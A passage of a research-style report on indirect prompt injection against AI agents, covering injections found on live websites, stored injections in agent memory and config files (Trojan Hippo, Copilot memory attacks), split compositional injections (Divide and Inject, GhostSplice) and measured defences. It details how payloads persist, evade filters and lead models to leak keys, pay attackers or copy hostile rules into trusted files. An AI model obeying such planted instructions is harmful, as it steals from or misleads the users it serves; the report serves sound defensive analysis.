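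Forcepoint argued that the exact amount and detailed steps in the PayPal payload showed that it was meant for immediate use. That may be true, but the example doesn't show that any agent read the payload or sent the money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that templates shared between websites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, but no evidence of coordination. Much of the reuse could come from site owners copying a joke or protest they had seen elsewhere.

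Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, studied injections on live web pages in 2026. Andrews notes that it listed ten ways to deliver the injected text, from zero-size letters to the fragment at the end of a web address. Social engineering, or persuading the model instead of using a technical trick, made up 85.2% of the jailbreak methods in its data. Khodayari and colleagues point out that the group also found disguised injections and injections that pages generate dynamically. Neither Unit 42 nor Google estimated how many web pages contain injections.

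Zscaler's findings from mid-2026 include the clearest example of an attempt to make money. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a website offering a fake add-on for the programming language Python. The page was full of hidden keywords to raise its search ranking, including the text of an error message that a programmer might search for. Human visitors saw a request to pay for a "developer key". Hidden text gave AI agents step-by-step instructions and code for paying a "license fee" in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

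This attack targets several of the stages described in the previous section. The keywords help with retrieval, since an agent searching for the error might find the page on its own. The payment looks like a normal part of installing software, so the model has less reason to flag it. The amount was only 0.0012 ETH. Zscaler suspects the attacker kept payments between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within typical agents' spending limits.

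Zscaler gave a test agent a browser and a payment tool, then ran it with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them (15%), including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This share of models can't be compared directly with the share of trials that Khodayari and colleagues report. The agent had considerable freedom in how it used its tools, and one that asked before spending money would have been safer.

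The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested, so there is no evidence that this page took money from anyone. The attacker may still consider the approach worthwhile, because the same page can cheat human visitors and adding instructions for agents takes almost no extra work. Zscaler linked the attacker's GitHub account to ten repositories connected with similar websites. Those sites requested small payments for other reasons, such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis.

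### What criminals discuss and sell

Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, also reports that sellers on criminal forums were developing, refining and advertising tools for indirect injection by July 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, sellers offer malicious prompts for web pages, emails, PDFs and calendar invitations at $150 a month.

The market suggests that some criminals expect to profit from these attacks, but an advertisement doesn't prove that the product works or that anyone has bought it. Sellers can also make money even if their buyers' attacks fail. ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses* adds that criminals still focus mainly on human targets.

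The most recent figures come from Bitsight, another security company, which followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol together rose by 67%. Because the figure combines three topics, it doesn't show how much of the increase was about injection. A post about an AI agent that scans websites for weaknesses would count too. All AI-related discussion on the forums grew by 45% over the same period, so the three topics grew by only about 15% relative to AI discussion overall. These figures count conversations, so they are weak evidence of the number of attacks.

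### What keyword searches miss

Both large scans began by searching for known phrases, which affected what they could find. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections tried to replace the model's task directly, usually with a command to ignore earlier instructions. Since the team had searched for such commands, the result is weak evidence of how common other approaches are.

Subtler attacks can avoid all the usual phrases. The EchoLeak email, for example, read like advice to an employee and never mentioned AI. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because their search may have missed disguised text, text in languages other than English, and instructions inside images. A language model could catch more of these cases by interpreting whole pages, but running one on a billion pages would be expensive, and instructions in the pages could mislead it.

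Compositional attacks are even harder to find this way, because a search that checks each page separately would miss pieces that look harmless on their own.

An attacker could also show the payload only to AI agents and send crawlers a harmless version of the page. Signals Corps found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. These sites could therefore have sent different text to different visitors, though this doesn't mean that they were hiding injections.

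Attackers who want to succeed have good reason to stop using the phrases that filters and researchers look for. As they do, keyword searches could find fewer injections even if attacks are increasing. Pranksters and protesters have less reason to change their wording, so future scans may count them more accurately than thieves.

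## Stored injection: instructions that persist in memory

An ordinary indirect injection has to work during the task in which the agent reads it, while a stored one can take effect in a later session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this difference to one in cross-site scripting, a web attack in which an attacker gets a website to deliver malicious code to a visitor's browser. The code may arrive in a single request, or the site may store it and deliver it to everyone who visits later.

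### From a saved sentence to an action

The injected text must first get into the store. Some systems save whole conversations automatically, including anything the agent repeated from an email. Others save something only when the model calls a memory tool, so the attacker has to trigger that call. A person can also put the text there. Developers share configuration files for coding agents in public repositories, and anyone who copies one into a project adopts every instruction in it, as Gadgil and colleagues point out.

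The text then has to remain in memory. The user may delete it, the software may drop old entries or merge them with newer ones, and some agents remove instructions that look suspicious.

In a later session, the software has to bring the text back into the context. It may load every saved note at the start or search for the notes closest to the user's message. Finally, the model has to follow the instructions in the text, and the agent needs a tool that can carry out the action. The attacker can make the instructions conditional, so that they take effect only when, for example, the user mentions a tax return.

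Let w be the chance that the text gets into the store, and p the chance that it takes effect in any one later session, which covers both retrieval and obedience. The chance of at least one effect over N sessions is

w × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

With invented values of w = 30% and p = 5%, the chance is 1.5% for a single later session and about 19% over 20 sessions. It can't exceed 30% over any number of sessions, because the note has no effect unless it is saved.

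This assumes that the note stays in the store and that each session has the same independent 5% chance of success. As with repeated attempts on one target, the real chance is lower if some notes work much better than others. If half of all saved notes never work and the other half work in 10% of sessions, the average is still 5% per session, but the chance of at least one success over 20 sessions falls to about 44%.

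Deleting the note also lowers the result. If the software removes every note after five sessions, the original 19% falls to about 7%. If each session instead ends with a 10% chance that someone deletes the note, the figure is about 10% over 20 sessions and hardly rises after that.

### Three kinds of store

| Store | How attacker text gets in | How it returns | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term user memory | The model saves a note, or the software extracts facts from conversations | As a full list in every session, or as the closest matches | Usually one user |
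| An agent's notes and configuration files | The agent, the user or an installed add-on edits a file | Automatically at the start, or when the agent opens the file | Anyone whose agent uses the same files |
| Knowledge base of a retrieval system | Someone uploads a document, or the software copies one from elsewhere | As passages that match a question | Everyone who searches it |

When an assistant loads its full list of saved facts, the attacker can rely on a malicious entry being included, but the user can also read the list and may notice a strange entry. A store that the software searches is harder to exploit, because the malicious entry has to match the user's question, but it is also harder to inspect. A knowledge base could affect the most people, since one document can reach every employee who asks about its subject.

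Early research on attacks against these stores assumed that the attacker had more access than later attacks needed. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, wrote malicious entries directly into an agent's memory or document store, while in MINJA the attacker planted them by chatting with the agent as a user. Security researchers have since planted memories in ChatGPT and Gemini using only outside content.

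### How untrusted text comes back as trusted

If the clerk's assistant saves a sentence from an email, the software may put it in the system prompt of the next session. The sentence first arrived as tool output, which has no authority, but nothing in the new context shows that a stranger wrote it.

Das and colleagues argue that instruction-hierarchy training can then help the attacker, because it strengthens models' trust in the system prompt. Similarly, Chang and colleagues explain that defences that restrict what untrusted sources can cause can work as designed and still miss the attack, because the later session may contain no text labelled as untrusted.

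An agent can move a payload to a more trusted place. In one experiment by Gadgil and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read a file of coding preferences that contained an instruction to install an outdated, vulnerable software package. It didn't install the package, so the attempt counted as a failed attack. But it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the file that OpenAI's coding agent Codex loads at the start of every session, and advised the user to install the package.

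### Delayed theft from an email assistant

Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant to test an attack they call Trojan Hippo. The attacker sends one email, and the user asks the assistant to read the inbox. If the attack works, the assistant saves a hidden instruction and carries on normally. Many sessions later, the user asks for help with a sensitive subject, such as taxes or a medical condition, and the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. They count the attack as a success only if the assistant's email contains all the personal information in the user's message.

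An automated search, similar to those that Nasr and colleagues used against published defences, wrote the malicious emails. It tried eight variants per round and stopped at a perfect score or after 40 rounds. The researchers then tested the best email on conversations that the search had not used. They did this for five sensitive topics and four kinds of memory:

- **Explicit list:** the model saves facts with a tool, and the software loads the full list every time.
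- **Extracted facts:** a second model condenses each exchange into short facts, and the software retrieves the ten closest ones. The researchers used Mem0, a popular open-source program.
- **Searchable history:** the software cuts old conversations into pieces and retrieves the eight closest ones.
- **Running history:** the software keeps the entire conversation history in the context and drops the oldest part when it runs out of room.

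The table gives success rates after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence for the memory. For GPT-5, the researchers reused the attacks developed against GPT-5-mini.

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, reused attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable history | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Running history | 100% | 60% | 35% |

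Against Gemini, the attack worked about as well after 100 sessions as it did immediately. The attacker therefore loses little by waiting, and can use the condition to delay the attack until a session contains something worth stealing. In the formula above, p is close to zero in most sessions and very high in a few.

The results for the two OpenAI models suggest that the design of the memory affects how hard it is to plant a payload. The explicit list requires the model to decide to save the payload, and attacks on it rarely succeeded. The two kinds of history save conversations automatically, and attacks on them succeeded far more often. Gemini, however, saved the payload in the explicit list and later obeyed it most of the time.

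These rates are for a capable attacker who knows the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory. Each figure comes from 60 runs but only five malicious emails, one per topic, so a single unusually good or bad email could shift it by up to 20 percentage points. The order of the harmless sessions also mattered. In 20 shuffled orderings tested with the running history, the attack succeeded every time in 14 and much less often in the other six.

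### Repeated and combined attacks on coding agents

Gadgil and colleagues studied what happens after a payload is already in an agent's files. They created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with two models each. They planted three payloads, each in the file where such an instruction would look most natural:

- A rule in a file that loads automatically required every new Python file to print the user's private SSH key, supposedly for a licence audit.
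- A note in the coding preferences called for the vulnerable software package.
- A rule in a file of general behaviour required the agent to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

To test whether effects build up, the researchers ran three sessions in a row, and changes the agent made to its files carried over from one to the next. The first and third sessions used ordinary tasks that could trigger the payload, and the second used an unrelated task. The table shows success rates in the first and third sessions, with ten trials of each attack. The last column shows the share of trials in which the payload was still in the agent's files at the end.

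| Model | Print the key | Install the package | Promote the card | Payload remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% → 100% | 80% → 10% | 10% → 0% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% → 0% | 70% → 90% | 0% → 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 40% → 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 80% → 10% | 100% → 90% | 73% |

Haiku is the clearest example of build-up. In the first session, it often wrote the key-printing code into a new file. In the last, it found that file and seemed to treat the code as normal for the project. This explanation is plausible, but the rise from six successes in ten trials to ten in ten could be chance. In another run of the same test, Haiku's first-session success rate was already 80%.

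Success rates rose in only two of the 12 combinations and fell in six, but some of the falls don't indicate resistance. Haiku often skipped the second installation because the vulnerable package was already there. The experiment gives much better evidence that payloads persist than that they grow stronger.

Persistence needs its own measurement because a model can ignore an injected rule without removing it. Opus identified the credit-card rule as a probable injection and ignored it, but usually asked the user whether to delete it rather than deleting it itself, so the rule stayed in the file. It would still be there if the user later switched to a weaker model, perhaps after reaching a usage limit. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 edited their files more readily, and often replaced the key-printing rule with a security rule of their own.

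The researchers also combined payloads, and the order made a large difference. When the package attack came first, it succeeded in 70% of trials with Opus and 50% with GPT-5.5. When it came after the key-printing attack, it never succeeded with either model. The researchers suspect that an openly malicious instruction made the models more likely to reject the next one. If so, an attacker would do better to plant only subtle instructions.

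The threat model doesn't cover how the payload gets written into memory. The researchers tried to make the agents save payloads from outside content and found it difficult, which seems to conflict with the results of Das and colleagues. But they made only a few preliminary attempts, which is a much weaker test than an automated search. The coding agents also had to choose to edit a file, while some of the email assistant's memories saved text automatically.

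Attackers can also avoid the problem by using ordinary software to write to the files. Gadgil and colleagues cite a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory, a route that Anthropic has since closed. They also cite a real campaign, documented by the security company Snyk, in which malicious add-ons poisoned agents' memory files.

### Microsoft Copilot's memory

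Johann Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on Embrace The Red, describes a stored injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot that Chang and colleagues use as one of their case studies. The attack began with a document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and asked whether it had been helpful. Any reply, positive or negative, met a condition hidden in the document, and Copilot then saved the attacker's instruction.

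From then on, whenever the user shared a password or code, Copilot created a small web page that loaded a font from the attacker's server, with the secret included in the font's address. The theft worked like the one in EchoLeak, but it could recur in every later conversation until someone deleted the memory. The only sign of the original attack was a small "Memory updated" label under the user's message.

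Waiting for a reply helped the attacker get past Copilot's safeguards, because the request to save a memory came after something the user had typed. The same method could also delete memories, which would let an attacker remove evidence or erase the user's real preferences.

This was a researcher's demonstration, not a known criminal attack. Rehberger began reporting the flaws to Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft said in December that it had fixed the memory flaw, and it closed the font route in March 2026.

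In a second case, the security company Varonis found a chain of flaws, which it called CoSnitch, in the consumer version of Copilot. Attackers could exploit them with malicious links and planted memories, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that the planted memories survived password changes and moves to a new device. These are the usual steps after someone breaks into an account, but they didn't remove the attacker's text because it was in the user's own saved data. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on August 18, 2026.

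### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of stored injection in the wild involves marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding hidden instructions to "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and also remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts included full advertising copy for the assistant to save.

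Like text that a website adds to a visitor's clipboard, the request is an indirect injection even though the user submits it. It is also a stored injection if the assistant saves the instruction.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links in email traffic. All were real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

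These are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the instructions. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could not reproduce some behaviour that people had previously reported in Copilot.

The number of prompts is also a poor measure of how many users were affected. One button on a popular site could reach more people than the other 49 prompts combined. Because Microsoft was looking at links in email, it would have missed instructions hidden in documents and buttons that people found only while browsing.

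### Why there is no trend, and why counts are too low

A single 60-day count can't show growth, although Microsoft calls the practice a growing trend. The two experiments measure success in tests and include no data on real attacks over time, so the evidence doesn't establish whether stored injections are becoming more common.

Counts are also likely to miss much of the harm. In the worked example, a test that ended after one later session would find the 1.5% and miss the rest of the 19%. Investigators in real companies have a similar problem. In a June 2026 post on protecting AI memory, Microsoft (2026) noted that the delay makes such attacks harder to investigate because they take effect outside their original context.

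The necessary records may not exist. Embrace The Red points out that in April 2026, Microsoft's documentation still said that changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in its audit logs. By June, Microsoft was recording memory updates in customers' logs. Better logging could raise the number of recorded incidents even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Planted recommendations may be the hardest stored injections to count. A user who gets biased advice about accounting software hasn't lost a password or file, and has little reason to suspect that a button they clicked last month affected the answer.

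### Protecting the store

Das and colleagues tested four defences, using a search that generated new attacks for each one. They also measured how well the assistant still did seven kinds of ordinary task. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable history.

| Defence | Attack success | Average task success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | The assistant forgets most of its own earlier suggestions |
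| Save nothing more in a session once the agent reads the inbox | 5% | 71% | The assistant can't recall what it learned there |
| Cut each saved entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Some entries lose their meaning |
| Record each entry's origin and restrict sending | 0% | 71% | The assistant can't read mail and then send a reply |

Keeping entries short is the weakest protection because an attacker can write a shorter payload. With the explicit list, it had no effect on the attack against Gemini, which still succeeded 85% of the time.

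Recording where each memory entry came from is a form of information-flow control. When the agent reads the inbox, the software marks the session as untrusted, and everything the agent saves during the rest of that session gets the same mark. If a later session retrieves a marked entry, that session becomes untrusted too, and the software blocks all outgoing mail. The payload therefore can't cause a theft by email, however persuasive it is, because ordinary software enforces the block.

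The guarantee holds only if the mark follows the text wherever it is copied. An agent that copied a payload into a new note without the mark would break the guarantee, and GPT-5.2's edit to AGENTS.md shows that agents do move instructions around. The policy is also very restrictive when the software loads every saved fact in each session. One harmless fact saved from an email would then block sending in every later session until someone removed the fact or approved the message.

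The best choice depends on what people use the assistant for. Das and colleagues found that, with searchable history, saving only the user's messages suited people who mostly handle email, while saving nothing after the assistant reads the inbox suited those who mainly want it to remember things. The averages don't show this difference because they weight all seven kinds of task equally.

That experiment did not include write approval, user isolation or expiry, which are supported mostly by argument. Microsoft 365 Copilot scans text for injections before saving it and checks whether each explicit request to save a memory fits what the user asked for. Microsoft gives no figures for how well this works.

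Rehberger recommends that a chatbot save a memory automatically only when the user clearly asked for it in their original message, and otherwise ask the user to approve it. This could have stopped the Einstein attack if Copilot had shown the full text of the proposed memory, since the user's "yes" answered a different question. But it would interrupt users more often, and people who see many such requests may approve them without reading. Microsoft notes that software usually updates memory in the background, when the user may not be there to approve the change. Gadgil and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, requiring review only for changes to the most influential files and letting less trusted files supply facts but not rules.

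Isolation keeps one user's memories out of other users' sessions. Microsoft recommends enforcing it with ordinary software instead of instructions to the model. Isolation limits how far a poisoned memory can spread, but it wouldn't protect the clerk, whose own assistant reads the attacker's email. It also prevents colleagues' assistants from sharing what they have learned.

Expiry helps most against payloads that need many sessions to succeed, as in the worked example. It helps less if the topic that triggers the payload comes up the next day. An attacker might also get around it with a payload that makes the agent save the instruction again, which would reset the expiry period. The user would also have to repeat genuine preferences every time they expired.

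Deleting a malicious entry may not undo its effects. Haiku had already copied the key-printing code into the project, where an agent in a later session could treat it as an example to follow. Cleaning up therefore means checking the files, notes and messages the agent produced while the entry was in its memory. This is practical only if the system recorded when the entry arrived and which sessions used it.

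## Compositional injection: instructions split across inputs

In a compositional injection, the attacker divides the instruction among several inputs, so no single text states what the attacker wants. Most stored injections do contain such a text, which a filter or a careful user could find.

### How pieces become an instruction

In the earlier example, one email gives a new address for the accounts archive and another asks for invoices to be copied to the archive. For the attack to work, the first email must still be in the agent's context or memory when it acts on the second. The agent also has to work out that "the archive" in the second email means the address in the first, infer the whole instruction, and carry it out.

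Agents are useful partly because they can combine information from separate inputs. A clerk who asks an assistant to pay a supplier expects it to take the amount from one message and the bank details from another.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which pieces can depend on each other. In the simplest, one piece gives an action and another its target. In a chain, the model needs each piece to interpret the next. In the hardest, two pieces together imply an idea that neither names, and the model has to infer it before the remaining pieces make sense.

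An attacker can also add a cue, a sentence telling the agent to find the pieces and act on them together. A cue makes the agent more likely to assemble the pieces, but a filter may detect it because it is itself an instruction.

The principle predates today's agents. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks a model for several harmless things in separate conversations and combines the answers. For example, ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but many of its individual functions are ordinary code. A filter that correctly approves each function will still have approved all the parts of the ransomware. The paper concludes that judging outputs can't guarantee safety without severely limiting what the model can do, and recommends standard security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

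Chang and colleagues point out that the two attacks differ in who combines the pieces. With mosaic prompts, the malicious user combines them outside the model and has to know how they fit together. In a compositional injection, the victim's agent combines them, using the victim's access.

### Where the pieces can be

| Location of the pieces | What brings them together | What a check would have to cover |
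|---|---|---|
| One document | The agent reads the document | The whole document |
| Several tool outputs | The results share one context | The whole context |
| Several sessions | The agent's memory | The context and the origin of saved notes |
| Several agents | Messages between the agents | The combined messages and their sources |

Splitting an instruction within one document is a borderline case, because no single sentence gives the instruction but one input contains every piece. In one of the ten styles of Geng and colleagues' adaptive attack, the attacking model divides a document into four or five parts and adds notes between them that look like formatting or reference data. A filter that checks one paragraph at a time could miss the attack, but a filter that checks the whole document has all the pieces.

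An attacker might split an instruction across **separate tool outputs**, such as two emails, or a web page and a calendar entry. A filter that checks one result at a time never has all the pieces, but they are all in the agent's context when it acts.

When the attacker spreads the pieces **across sessions**, the agent has to save the first piece and retrieve it later, so the attack is also a stored injection. As with other stored injections, the saved piece may no longer show that a stranger supplied it.

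Finally, an attacker can split an instruction **across agents**. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, calls these attacks "compositional fragment traps". The attacker puts harmless-looking pieces in web pages, emails, PDFs and calendar notes. Different agents read the pieces and pass on what they found. The instruction becomes complete only when the system merges their reports, so no agent's own filter has checked the whole attack.

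The paper calls this trap "currently more hypothetical" than others. Its main evidence is research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that attackers usually plant in a model during training. In experiments, backdoors that activate only when several separate keys appear have worked well and rarely activated by accident. This is weak evidence about injection, because an attacker who sends emails can't train the model to respond to them. Agents also tend to summarise what they pass on, and a summary could drop the detail that the attack depends on.

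### Why checking each input can miss the attack

A filter on the clerk's inbox could correctly classify each archive email as harmless on its own, because companies change addresses and colleagues ask for copies of invoices. A stricter filter would block genuine office mail along with the attack.

Chang and colleagues say that detection may require linking information across sources and retaining it over successive interactions. A filter that has to consider every combination needs a lot of computation, since an inbox of 1,000 emails contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Checking only the texts in the agent's current context greatly reduces the work, but a model doing this check has to connect the same pieces of text as the agent and then recognise that the combined instruction is malicious.

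The assistant's final action is easier to inspect than the separate pieces of the instruction. However the attacker divided the instruction, the assistant eventually tries to send an invoice to an address outside the company, and software can check the address before the email goes out. This works only if the software can identify the address as wrong. If the assistant has already added it to an approved list under the name "accounts archive", the email may look normal.

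### The attacker's trade-off

Splitting an instruction creates more ways for the attack to fail. If the agent reads each piece independently with probability q, it reads all n pieces with probability qⁿ. With q = 50%, it reads all of a two-piece instruction 25% of the time and all of a five-piece instruction about 3% of the time.

Whether splitting an instruction across emails helps the attacker depends on the filter and on how many emails the agent reads. Suppose the filter stops 90% of emails that contain the whole instruction but only 5% of emails that contain one piece, and the agent reads half of the emails that get through. The whole instruction then reaches the agent 5% of the time, and both pieces reach it about 23% of the time (0.5² × 0.95²). If the agent reads only 5% of the emails that get through, the figures are 0.5% and 0.23%, so splitting more than halves the attacker's chances.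 To break even, the agent must read about 11% of the emails that get through if the instruction is split in two, and about 34% if it is split in three.

These calculations don't include the chance that the agent fails to connect the pieces or to obey them. They suggest that an attacker should use few pieces and put them where the agent is almost certain to look.

An attacker can make it more likely that the agent reads both pieces of a split instruction. If the pieces are in two emails that arrive on the same morning, a request to summarise the day's mail will bring in both. If they are on two web pages, the first can direct the agent to the second, so the agent doesn't have to find it by chance. The attacker can also send several copies of each piece, though repetition may attract attention.

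Memory weakens the trade-off further. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of reading each piece in any session. Without memory, it has to read both in the same session, which has about a 5% chance of happening at least once in 20 sessions. If the agent saves every piece it reads and can retrieve it later, the chance of having both after 20 sessions is about 41%. Real agents save much less, but the comparison shows how persistent memory can make a split attack practical when a single session would not.

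### The "Divide and Inject" experiment

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents that use tools would reconstruct and follow a split instruction. The study used seven models in simulated email, GitHub (software hosting) and Slack (workplace messaging) settings. Each setting had three ordinary user tasks, and each task had nine attack goals covering data theft, damage to someone's reputation and deletion of data, for a total of 81 combinations of task and goal per model.

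The attack consisted of two fragments and a general cue, placed in long, unrelated text that the agent retrieved with its tools. Neither fragment was supposed to contain the complete instruction, and the cue could not mention the action or its target.

An automated search started with nine versions of each attack and ran the agent on all of them. One language model graded how close each version came to the goal and explained what had gone wrong, and another used this feedback to write at most six new versions per round. The search stopped after a successful attack, after eight rounds without improvement, or after 20 rounds in total, so it ran the agent at most 129 times per goal.

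For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of search with a whole instruction and no unrelated text. They based this version on Trojan Hippo, Das and colleagues' stored injection. The table shows the share of combinations in which the search achieved the attacker's goal. Both split versions used about 8,000 tokens of unrelated text.

| Model | Stated whole | Split within one text | Split across tool outputs |
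|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

Overall, splitting the instruction raised the attack success rate from 32.8% to 61.4%. The increase was largest in Slack, from 15.9% to 55.0%, and smallest on GitHub, from 50.8% to 59.3%. Splitting helped most against models such as Qwen that seldom followed the whole instruction but could still be steered by fragments. It helped little against GPT-4.1, which already followed whole instructions more than half the time. On Ministral, a different search that kept the instruction whole succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for fragments in one text. An attacker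 therefore has little reason to split an instruction if the target readily follows ordinary injections.

However, the 61.4% comes from attacks with all the pieces in one text, which is the borderline case. The last column is the better test of compositional injection. There, splitting the instruction raised the average by only eight percentage points over stating it whole, and it helped with four of the seven models. With about 16,000 tokens of unrelated text, the average was 47.6%. To help the attack, this version also repeated each fragment three times and opened with a note encouraging the agent to remember and combine related information. The experiment shows that agents can assemble instructions from separate tool outputs, but it gives only modest evidence that splitting them works better than stating them whole.

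### Which parts of the attack mattered

To separate the effect of splitting from that of the unrelated text, Lee and colleagues ran four versions on the four models with the largest gains.

| Form of the instruction | No unrelated text | About 8,000 tokens of it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Two fragments and a cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Fragments never succeeded without the unrelated text, even though each of the 324 combinations had its own search. This is surprising because fragments should be easier to combine when they are close together. The models may have treated the unusual arrangement as suspicious when there was little other text. But in tests by Fu and colleagues, models often complied with split requests that had no added text around them, so distance isn't always necessary. The experiment doesn't settle why distance mattered so much here.

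The team also removed pieces from attacks that had worked. The cue alone never succeeded, so the agents needed information from the fragments. With the cue and one fragment, success ranged from zero to 29.3%, depending on the model and setting. Some fragments therefore revealed more of the instruction than intended, and a filter that inspected each fragment separately might have caught them.

Without the automated search, fragments in long text succeeded only 5.1% of the time. A real attacker may not be able to run this search, because it requires repeated access to a copy of the victim's agent, including its tool calls and the results of its actions. An attacker can get that access to a popular coding assistant by installing it, but probably not to a company's private email system.

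These rates count a goal as achieved if any of up to 129 runs succeeds, so they can't be compared with per-attempt rates from public competitions. An attack with a fixed 0.74% chance of success per run would succeed at least once in 129 runs about 61% of the time. The whole-instruction search had the same budget, so comparing the two searches' rates is fairer than considering either rate alone.

The study also tested no dedicated defences. It shows that splitting can get past a model's own resistance, but not how often the attack would get past a filter. A filter might look for the cue, since ordinary emails rarely ask the reader to collect labelled fragments and act on them. The search could then produce a subtler cue, as adaptive attacks on other defences have done. The archive emails need no cue, because the second refers to the first as an ordinary message would.

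Users could also notice the attacks. When the fragments were in one text, agents completed the user's original task in only about half of the cases, and a clerk who gets no summary may investigate.

### Instructions split across a tool server

ASSET Research Group tested a setting in which the attacker can reliably place every piece of an instruction. A malicious server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol can put one piece in a tool's description, which the agent's software loads automatically, and another in a result the server returns.

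The Hacker News (2026) reported in August on the group's technique, called GhostSplice. In one version, the server offers a tool that supposedly checks files and has several blank fields with meaningless names. A later result specifies which files' contents belong in the fields, including private keys and customer data. The agent fills in the fields and sends them, which delivers the contents to the attacker.

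Across 11 models, average compliance rose from 42% when the instruction was in one piece to 82% when it was split in two. Three of the models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, went from 0% to 100%. If all three were among the 11, they account for about two thirds of the rise, and the effect on the others was much smaller on average.

The plain form also worked better than elaborate stories about company rules, which added a claim the model could reject. If the one-piece version was worded differently, that could explain part of the difference.

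Results varied with the client, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. GPT-5.4 complied 90% of the time in Cursor and 100% in OpenAI's Codex, but never in Claude Code. Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied when the researchers called the model directly, but always did in a three-piece test in Cursor. The Haiku comparison changes both the client and the number of pieces, so we can't tell which mattered. The GPT-5.4 result is stronger evidence that controls around the model can stop an attack that the model would otherwise comply with.

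Although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% throughout the published results, in one test it removed the obvious secrets but still sent private source code that contained a key.

These are the group's own results from isolated projects with fake credentials. The attack also assumes that a developer has already connected the malicious server and that the agent can read the files. The Hacker News reports that ASSET recommends treating everything a server returns as data, and checking values from one tool's output before they enter a request to another tool. The second rule would block the step in which GhostSplice assembles the theft, but it would also interrupt many legitimate tasks that use one tool's result in another.

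### Does the risk grow with capability?

An attack that depends on connecting two distant sentences fails if the model can't connect them. As models handle longer contexts and draw better inferences, attackers can split instructions more subtly, using more pieces and no cue to combine them. *PEAR* (2025) found that stronger pairings of a planning model with one that carries out the plan were more susceptible to adversarial instructions, although it did not test instructions split into harmless-looking parts.

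The opposing argument is that a model that can infer the whole instruction can also infer that it is malicious. The most direct evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who hid 100 harmful requests in text given to 15 models, either whole or in fragments, and then asked the models to bring the information together. With no added text, the models handled all 100 whole requests safely, but an average of 60% when each request was split into two fragments. In contexts of 64,000 tokens, the averages were 95% for whole requests and 45% for split ones.

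The models could reconstruct harmless goals from similar fragments with high accuracy, so they probably understood the harmful requests too, but didn't apply the judgment they would have applied if the requests had been stated openly. Letting models reason for longer improved their refusals, partly because they recognised harmful intent more often, but it required more computing and still left some unsafe answers.

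Newer models resist split instructions better than older ones in some tests and worse in others. With two fragments and no added text, GPT-4.1 was safe 27% of the time, GPT-5.1 77% and GPT-5.2 87%, and the newer GPT models kept most of this advantage in long contexts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was safe more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash without added text (33% against 7%) but less often at 64,000 tokens (2% against 19%). In the tests by Lee and colleagues, attacks with the fragments in one text succeeded 58.0% of the time against GPT-4.1, 65.4% against GPT-5.1 and 8.6% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

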